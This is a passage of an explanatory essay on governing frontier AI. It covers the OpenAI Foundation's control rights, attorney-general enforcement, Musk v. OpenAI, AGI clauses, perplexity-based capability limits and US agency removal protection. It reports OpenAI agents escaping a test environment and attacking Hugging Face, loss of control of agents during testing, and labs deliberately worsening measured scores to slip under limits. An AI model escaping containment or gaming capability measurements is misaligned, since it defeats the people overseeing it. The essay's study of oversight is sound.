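If the Foundation surrendered its Class N shares, it would lose its exclusive right to appoint directors and its approval rights, which last only while it holds the shares. The memorandum does not tie the safety committee's powers to Class N, so the Foundation might end up as a very rich shareholder that could still stop a model's release but had no say over who ran the company.

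The question matters now because OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Listings invite demands for simpler share structures, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both Class N and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. OpenAI's structure also once had end conditions tied to artificial general intelligence, which raise separate difficulties.

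### A lawyer for all of humanity

The Foundation's directors can dismiss the company's directors, but the Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could dismiss its own. In practice, its sitting directors choose their fellow directors. The settlement gives neither state a seat on the Foundation's board or a vote on who serves on it.

A charity serves an indefinite group of people who are too scattered to defend their own interests, so English law gave that job to the Crown's attorney general and American states gave it to theirs. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". If the Foundation's directors breach their duties, for example by keeping a company director who is undermining the mission, Jennings or Bonta can take them to court. A judge can then order a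 remedy, which may include removal in a serious enough case.

The attorneys general are an odd choice to represent humanity. Delaware has about a million people, and the rest of the world had no vote on its attorney general. Bonta also had his own constituents to consider. His office's memorandum opens by praising OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters in California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists the promise to stay in the state alongside the concessions on safety. That promise seems to do little for someone in Lagos, but a representative with a small local bias is still much better than none.

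Attorneys general also have many other duties, and most states assign only a handful of lawyers to charities. Jennings had to hire outside counsel and a financial adviser to review one transaction, and the review took more than a year.

Members of the public generally cannot sue in the attorney general's place. Courts fear that if everyone who might benefit from a charity could sue it, charities would spend their money on lawyers. The usual exceptions are fellow trustees or directors, people with a special and definite interest, and sometimes donors who attached conditions to their gifts. Kolter and Christiano therefore matter for more than their two votes, because a director who sits only on the Foundation's board has less reason to stay quiet and may be able to sue.

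### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued as a donor in federal court in California in 2024, after dropping an earlier case in state court. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which Altman and Brockman had breached by turning OpenAI towards profit. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted the two men dismissed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit.

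Musk could sue only if his gifts came with binding terms, which would create a trust that he could ask a court to enforce. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze the restructuring because she considered it a "toss-up" whether such a trust existed, as reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered a faster trial because of the public interest at stake, and Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to block the conversion if there was a trust. Jennings, who had a much clearer right to represent the beneficiaries, took part only by filing an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* describes the filings.

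In the 2026 order, which FindLaw reproduces, the judge refused OpenAI's request to end the case before trial. She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost his standing by giving the money through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment.

The trial opened on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's gifts were unconditional. After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known of the alleged breach more than three years before he filed. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, 18 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations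 that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that the jurors stopped at the first question on the form. So the court never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard for donors to challenge a trust that changes gradually. OpenAI moved from pure nonprofit to capped profit in 2019 and to a public benefit corporation in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the last. Attorneys general have longer to sue. California's, for example, has ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust.

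Musk's suit also illustrates why courts are wary of private enforcers. He ran a competing AI company, and a victory would have removed the leaders of its best-known rival. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI argued that he had poached its staff to build that company, but the jury never reached this defence. But few disinterested people could have paid for such a case.

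### How Hawaii removed the Bishop Estate's trustees

Attorneys general have forced out the leaders of very rich charities before, though slowly. The best-known American example is the Bishop Estate. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop died in 1884 and left her land, roughly a tenth of Hawaii, to found the Kamehameha Schools. By the 1990s the estate was worth billions and was among the richest charities in the country. Its five trustees each received about $900,000 a year. Her will had the justices of the state supreme court choose new trustees, and by then the seats had become rewards for people with political connections.

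In May 1997 alumni, parents and teachers marched against the trustees' handling of the schools. That August five respected local figures, including a federal judge and a law professor, published "Broken Trust", a long newspaper essay that described how badly the trustees were running the estate and how politics shaped their appointments. Within days the governor ordered the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate.

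The trustees used the estate's money and lawyers to fight Bronster, the attorney general. She asked a court to remove them in 1998, but for months nothing decisive happened. Meanwhile, two trustees sued to remove a third, Lokelani Lindsey. In late April 1999 the state senate, where the trustees had friends, voted 14 to 11 against giving Bronster a second term, so she lost office before the trustees did.

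The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had been auditing the estate at the same time. It threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. Losing the exemption would have exposed the schools to years of back taxes. The state court had already appointed separate trustees to handle the tax case because the regular ones had a personal stake in it. On 6 May 1999 one judge removed Lindsey. The next day another judge suspended three of the others and accepted the resignation of the fifth. By the end of the year all five had left permanently.

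About 21 months passed between the governor's order and the court's, and the effort might well have failed without the IRS, which controlled the tax exemption that the estate could not do without. The OpenAI Foundation is also tax-exempt, so the IRS could make a similar threat. But the IRS answers to the president, who might want something from OpenAI, and losing the exemption would hurt the Foundation's grants much more than the company that trains the models.

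Musk's case also took about 21 months from filing to verdict, which is a long time in AI. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites an OpenAI prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranges from several months to several years. If a removal case were filed in response to such a breakthrough, the trustee could easily become much harder to remove before the case ended.

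### The first year under the settlement

The settlement's first serious test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The safety committee's power to halt releases was of little use because the models were unreleased. The committee also oversees model development, but no outsider knows whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

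Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each of the 20 commitments in September. It judged that OpenAI had kept five, including the Foundation's power over company directors, and presumed that it had kept eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the promise of a majority of independent company directors. The remaining four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. The review could find no staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

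The eight presumptions may be the most informative part of the review. Under the settlement, the attorneys general receive regular briefings but the public receives little information, so the beneficiaries have to trust the attorneys general to ask good questions.

The Report Card is harsher on the board, judging that it meets the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. It counts more than $2 billion in personal stakes that Altman holds in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs another company that is an OpenAI partner. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July, and Not For Private Gain notes that their banks are OpenAI customers. Banking expertise makes sense for a company preparing to sell shares, but it is less clear how these appointments help a charity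 that is supposed to check that company.

OpenAI's side came out mainly at the Musk trial, where Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that the halting power works, at least when using it causes only a modest delay. Taylor's testimony was less reassuring, because he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. OpenAI has also told reporters that it is focused on empowering the Foundation, which it called one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever. Christiano's appointment, six weeks before the deadline, answered one criticism and put a safety specialist on the committee. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety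 practices.

In November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its front page, but none on charity. A court could use the cited laws to restrain how OpenAI tests its models and to fine it. To remove the Foundation's directors, Bonta would more naturally bring a case like Bronster's.

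Bonta may have trouble getting the facts he needs. The memorandum promises his office quarterly access to senior company staff and timely information. Yet he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about, after admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His lawyers also quote a sentence warning that AI could soon slip irreversibly out of control, and attribute it to current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano had published the same sentence on the day he joined the Foundation's board.

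## OpenAI's end conditions tied to artificial general intelligence

Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation's has a goal that, once achieved, would end its work. But OpenAI has written two such conditions before, both tied to AGI. One in its contract with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's technology. Another in its 2018 Charter would have required OpenAI to stop competing with a safer rival. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a related limit, a score that no laboratory's models should exceed until safeguards were good enough.

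### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, on terms that gave it rights only to technology short of AGI. Investors could earn money from everything OpenAI built before AGI, and the nonprofit would keep AGI itself for humanity. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

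OpenAI's public definition of AGI depends on the phrase "most economically valuable work", which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does better than people at 80% of desk work and 10% of physical work, measured by the wages paid for each. If desk work earns 55% of all wages, AI does better at 48.5% of all work, so AGI has not arrived. If desk work earns 60%, the figure rises to 52%, which meets the definition. Someone could change the result by deciding whether a nurse's paperwork counts as desk work, and billions of dollars for Microsoft would depend on that decision.

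OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to define AGI more precisely. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the clause's history on a personal blog, quotes a December 2024 report in The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is specific but strange for a charity, because a company could reach it by selling advertising, while a dangerous system might earn nothing. It also meant that Microsoft would lose its rights only once a system existed that could generate enough profit to pay it everything it was owed. Because the test was the ability to generate the profits, someone would still have had to forecast them, and the companies could have disagreed, with OpenAI citing its business plan and Microsoft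 citing OpenAI's losses.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not say who would choose the experts, what definition they would use or how long they could take.

The new terms also made the panel's verdict matter less. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, a cap on computing power applied, but the cap was far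 above what the leading models of the day had needed for training.

In February 2026 the companies were still describing the AGI arrangements as unchanged, Willison found, but in late April they dropped the clause, so the panel never had to rule. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reads those words as the end of the AGI condition.

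This was probably a sensible trade for the two companies, since neither now has to worry about the other's opinion about AGI. But they could bargain away a clause that was originally meant to protect everyone else. Not For Private Gain had already listed the nonprofit's governance of AGI, once developed, among the things lost in the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation can still choose the company's directors, but those directors can't withdraw a model that Microsoft has licensed through 2032.

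### A promise to stand aside

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The promise matched how OpenAI's leaders then talked about the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

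The trigger specifies a probability and a period, but the Charter does not assign anyone to estimate the probability. By default the job falls to OpenAI, which would have to judge a rival's unreleased models from outside. It would also have to agree that the rival was value-aligned and careful, and companies seldom say this about their closest competitor.

The words "before we do" make the promise even easier to avoid. If OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 65%, the rival has passed the suggested trigger, but OpenAI can reply that it is ahead and that the promise doesn't apply. When laboratories are close together, their chances tend to rise together, so the promise might bind only a company willing to admit that it is behind.

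OpenAI has never publicly invoked the Charter's promise to stand aside for a careful rival and help it. It probably came nearest in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman reportedly approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies. Amodei declined. By 2026 there was a reasonable case for at least discussing the promise. OpenAI had predicted that it might fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded partly out of concern for safety, was a close competitor. Automated research is not AGI by the Charter's definition, but anyone who believed the prediction would find it hard to put Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years far below even.

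Whether the promise still stands is unclear. The new operating principles that Altman published in April 2026, a day before the Microsoft clause ended, omit it, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*. They also commit OpenAI to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", according to Index.vn. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, and according to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the promise survived the 2025 restructuring with the rest of the Charter. Whether it stands may make little practical difference, because without a certifier nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it.

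### A limit on a score

The November 2026 proposal starts from perplexity, which a laboratory can calculate. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. The tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The average of −ln *p* over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

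In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's perplexity scores and argued for using such scores across the industry. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

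Eight days later Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and laboratories would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh for an opening proposal, but OpenAI had left a similar gap before. In 2023 it wrote that people around the world should democratically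 decide the bounds for AI, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

A perplexity threshold could also settle only when a laboratory should stop. Someone would still have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough to continue, and so far laboratories make that judgment themselves.

There might not be much time to judge. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A laboratory would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

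### How to fail a test on purpose

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using the loss as a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers train a model in two main stages: pretraining, where it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. Loss covers only pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped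 the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse, for example by adjusting how it trains, without weakening the final model. A good examiner can make it hard for candidates to get a higher mark than they deserve, but anybody can get a lower one on purpose, and a limit on capability gives laboratories a reason to do so.

Even an honest laboratory could end up on the wrong side of the limit because of how it measures its score. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim (2026), points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose that the values of −ln *p* for a long passage add up to 1,000 for each of two equally good models. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8.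 If the other's splits it into 1,600, the score is about 0.63, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this. Other differences are harder to remove, because each laboratory measures on its own data. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

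The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan has a stake too, since Anthropic would have to obey any limit, but the first objection does not depend on Kaplan's word. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which predates the reply, OpenAI's own graph shows the same problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz still thought the measure highly useful, mainly for following one company's models over time.

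Kaplan would keep the loss as one measure and add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they involve more judgement, so they bring back some of the vagueness of the AGI clause. They are also getting harder to apply. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

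An outside certifier would help counter the temptation to slant the result, but it would still have to get its evidence from the laboratory. For example, METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had occurred. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the verdict.

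### A date as a backstop

A calendar date, such as 2032, avoids most of these problems. Anyone can tell whether it has passed without access to a laboratory, and trustees cannot deliberately delay it. The Microsoft contract kept its dates when the AGI clause was removed.

Whoever sets a date has to guess, though. Anyone who chose one in 2025 by extending the trend in OpenAI's scores would have expected progress seven times slower than what followed. The parties can also agree to change the date, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they extended the licence to 2032.

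The "whichever is first" rule in the 2025 clause on research rights suggests a better way to use dates. A trust over AI could end when an independent certifier found that its condition had been met, or after eight years, whichever came first. If the world was ready in year three but the trustees stalled, they would gain at most five years. Without the date, they could dispute the condition indefinitely. In Bosnia, a list of conditions has kept an international official in place long past the planned closing date. Someone other than the trustees would need to hold the power to extend the eight years.

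The same backstop would be dangerous for a limit on capability. If the limit expired on a fixed date, a laboratory could wait until then and go ahead whether or not anyone had built the safeguards. A safety limit should therefore hold until somebody outside lifts it, even though a trustee's power should lapse unless somebody outside renews it. The OpenAI Foundation has both kinds of power, because it appoints the company's directors and its safety committee can halt a release, so a single expiry date for the whole arrangement would be a mistake. The right to appoint directors could pass to a successor on a fixed day, but the power to halt a release should continue until the successor is ready to use it.

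## Removal protection for independent US agencies

A government regulator would be an obvious successor to a company's trustees, and the United States had a standard design for one, called an independent agency. Congress would create a commission of about five experts, give them long, staggered terms, and let the president dismiss them only for cause. The Supreme Court approved this design in 1935 but ended its approval on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president can probably now dismiss the members of most such commissions at will.

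### A one-line letter

The US Constitution describes how presidents appoint senior officials and how Congress impeaches them, but it doesn't mention any other way to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss executive officials at will. The case concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom Woodrow Wilson had fired without the Senate consent that a statute required.

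Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. Under the statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave none of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

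The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). They said that the FTC, unlike the post office, was not really executive. It advised courts, reported to Congress and filled in the details of a general law, work they called "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative". They also reasoned that someone who holds an office at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to defy that person.

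Humphrey himself was an awkward example of neutral expertise. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion in 2026 that Humphrey got the post after losing a Senate race, apparently as a reward for party loyalty, and had ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. The rule allowing removal only for cause protected commissioners whether or not they were neutral experts.

Within weeks, the House used the ruling to add the same protection to the bill for a new labour relations board. Congress later gave the same protection to dozens of other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which may be the closest existing model for a body that licenses dangerous AI.

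### How the justices narrowed the protection

*Humphrey's Executor* depended on the claim that the FTC was not executive, and this became harder to believe as the commission gained power to write binding rules and seek large penalties. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the justices upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. But they conceded that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive to some degree. Removal protection had outlived its original justification, and over the next three decades the justices refused to extend it to new kinds of agency:

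- *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditors. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove its members, and only for cause, while the justices assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. They struck down the double protection.
- *Seila Law* (2020) ended protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because a single director led the agency instead of a commission.
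- *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, although its powers were narrower. Joe Biden replaced its director the same day.

By then the protection was safe only for commissions that closely resembled the FTC of 1935.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three.

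Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot enforce the laws alone and so needs officials who answer to the president. If the president cannot dismiss them, no elected official is responsible for what they do. He relied heavily on the first Congress's debate in 1789 over how to remove the heads of the new departments, in which James Madison persuaded Congress that removal was part of the president's power. On this view, Congress cannot limit dismissals, just as it cannot limit pardons.

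Roberts listed three FTC powers that count as executive. The agency writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and enforces the rules through its own hearings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. The majority said that *Humphrey's Executor* survived only in the idea that an agency with no executive power at all might fall outside the rule, and it overruled the rest.

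Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution's silence on removal left the matter to Congress and the president. Congress had been creating commissions with removal protection since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws. She also thought the other safeguards were worth little without removal protection. A limit of three commissioners from one party does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

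Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that no president could control them. The president now holds all of that power, and a business out of favour might face several agencies at once, all directed by one person.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It also notes that the majority did not settle whether Congress may still protect junior officials from removal by the president. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal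 employees. If so, the president could fire a commission's model testers as easily as its commissioners.

### Why the Federal Reserve escaped

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided the same day, Roberts and four other justices sided with Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whom Trump had tried to fire. In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the housing agency whose head had lost removal protection in *Collins*, publicly accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump called for her resignation less than half an hour later and fired her within the week. No president before him had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years.

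The Fed's exemption rests on history. Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and another in 1816. Both influenced the money supply, and private shareholders chose most or all of their directors. Roberts reasoned that the founders knew even a suspicion of political meddling could badly damage a currency, and that the modern Fed continues their practice. This exemption is narrower than one for expert bodies, or for bodies whose decisions need a long view. Sotomayor asked why the founders' reasoning should apply only to monetary policy, when Congress had good grounds for keeping politics out of nuclear safety too.

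The majority also rejected the government's three main arguments, any of which would have turned removal for cause into removal at will:

- The government said that courts could not review the president's reasons. The majority held that they can, though deferentially.
- The government said that almost any concern about an official's conduct or fitness was enough. The majority required a substantial cause. Judges should look at how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and ask whether it shows unfitness or is a pretext for installing somebody more agreeable. They rejected Cook's own, stricter definition as well, and left the exact boundary open.
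- The government said that a court could not keep an official in office during the lawsuit. The majority held that it can, which matters because otherwise the president would have the seat for as long as the case lasted.

They decided the case on procedure. When Congress gives an official a fixed term and allows removal only for cause, the official must hear the charges and have a chance to answer before dismissal. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of letters would have met these requirements, but a social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not.

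*Cook* was an early ruling on whether Cook could keep her job while the case continued, so it did not settle whether she had done anything wrong. The government had not disputed that the Fed's protection was constitutional, and the majority addressed this only because Justice Clarence Thomas raised it in dissent. The vote was five to four, so the Fed's exemption looks less secure than the ruling against the FTC.

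### Resisting a president and answering to one

A commission might have to decide whether a company may release a new AI model when the company's owner is a friend of the president or the armed forces want the model quickly. If the president can dismiss commissioners at will, a commissioner who thinks the release should be blocked risks losing the job by voting no. Removal protection lets that commissioner vote honestly and stay in office. It also helps before anybody makes a threat, because officials who know they can lose their jobs learn to avoid decisions that might annoy the president.

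But the commissioner may be wrong, and the public did not elect her. If a stubborn commission blocks a model that would save many lives, voters cannot remove its members. They can only vote for a president who promises to remove them, and that promise is hard to keep when the law allows removal only for cause. Roberts also doubted that protected agencies are free of politics. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, wrote that shielding officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

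Sotomayor answered that voters have ways to influence agencies other than dismissal at will. The president picks the FTC's chair, influences agencies' budgets and can still remove a commissioner who neglects the work, and the FTC's priorities have visibly changed from one administration to the next. Dismissal at will may still be the only quick way to overcome a majority of commissioners determined to resist. But it gives voters only crude control, because they choose a president once every four years, on everything from taxes to war, and few would switch sides over an AI regulator.

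The argument for removal protection seems strongest when the commission may have to refuse the president, which would happen often with AI because governments want the technology for themselves. The argument is weaker if the commission itself holds powerful AI, because protection would then entrench a body that could do a great deal of harm. Congress could more safely protect commissioners whose only power is to block what others do.

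### Emptying the seats

A president can also disable a commission by leaving it without enough members to vote. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether US counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats and needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions. On 27 January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. Two weeks later she described a limited, "sub-quorum" workload, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

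The board still existed and its mandate had not changed, but Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez (2025) argued in *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* that the firings left it unable to oversee effectively. They argued that this endangered an agreement that lets companies move personal data from Europe to the United States.

Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their case was harder than Slaughter's in one way, because the board's statute sets six-year terms but does not expressly limit dismissal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Judge Reggie Walton inferred a limit from the board's purpose. He wrote that without one, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal,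 judge rules* reported.

Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while it considered the appeal. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Felten's term had ended two days after the firing, and the law would have let Felten stay for at most one more year. That year ran out while the appeal was on hold. In November 2026, more than 21 months after the firings, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the courts to protect the board. A president can therefore get much of the benefit of winning such a lawsuit by keeping the seats empty while it continues.

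*Slaughter* made the method easier to use. Within two weeks of the ruling, Trump had removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that helps states run elections (Blacksberg 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Career staff could continue daily work, but the midterm elections were four months away and the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*).

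Removal protection would not stop a president from declining to nominate anyone as terms expire. Congress can guard against that by letting members stay until a successor takes office, though the privacy board's members can stay for only a year. Without a time limit, a commission could never run out of members through neglect alone, but a member appointed for six years might serve for twenty if the president and the Senate could not agree on a replacement.

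### What Congress could still build for AI

If Congress created an AI commission that wrote binding safety standards, licensed models, fined laboratories after its own hearings or sued them on the government's behalf, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, because Roberts called those powers executive.

A body that only tested models, investigated accidents and published its findings would have a better chance of keeping its removal protection. Roberts cited a 1976 decision under which "investigative and informative" work may count as help for Congress. But Sotomayor named the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. The privacy board also mostly investigates and advises, so its case may be an early indication of how courts will treat such bodies. The power to force a laboratory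 to hand over a model for testing would be harder to classify.

| Design | Who could dismiss its members | What it could do about an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission with fixed, staggered terms but no protection | The president, at any time | Forbid release, fine the laboratory or sue it |
| Advisory or investigative body | Unsettled | Publish a warning |
| Federal courts | Congress, by impeaching a judge | Order a halt, if somebody brings a case |
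| State agency | Whoever state law names | Restrict it within the state |
| Private body | Whoever its founding documents name | Whatever its contracts or shares allow |
| International body | Usually its member states | Ask governments to act |

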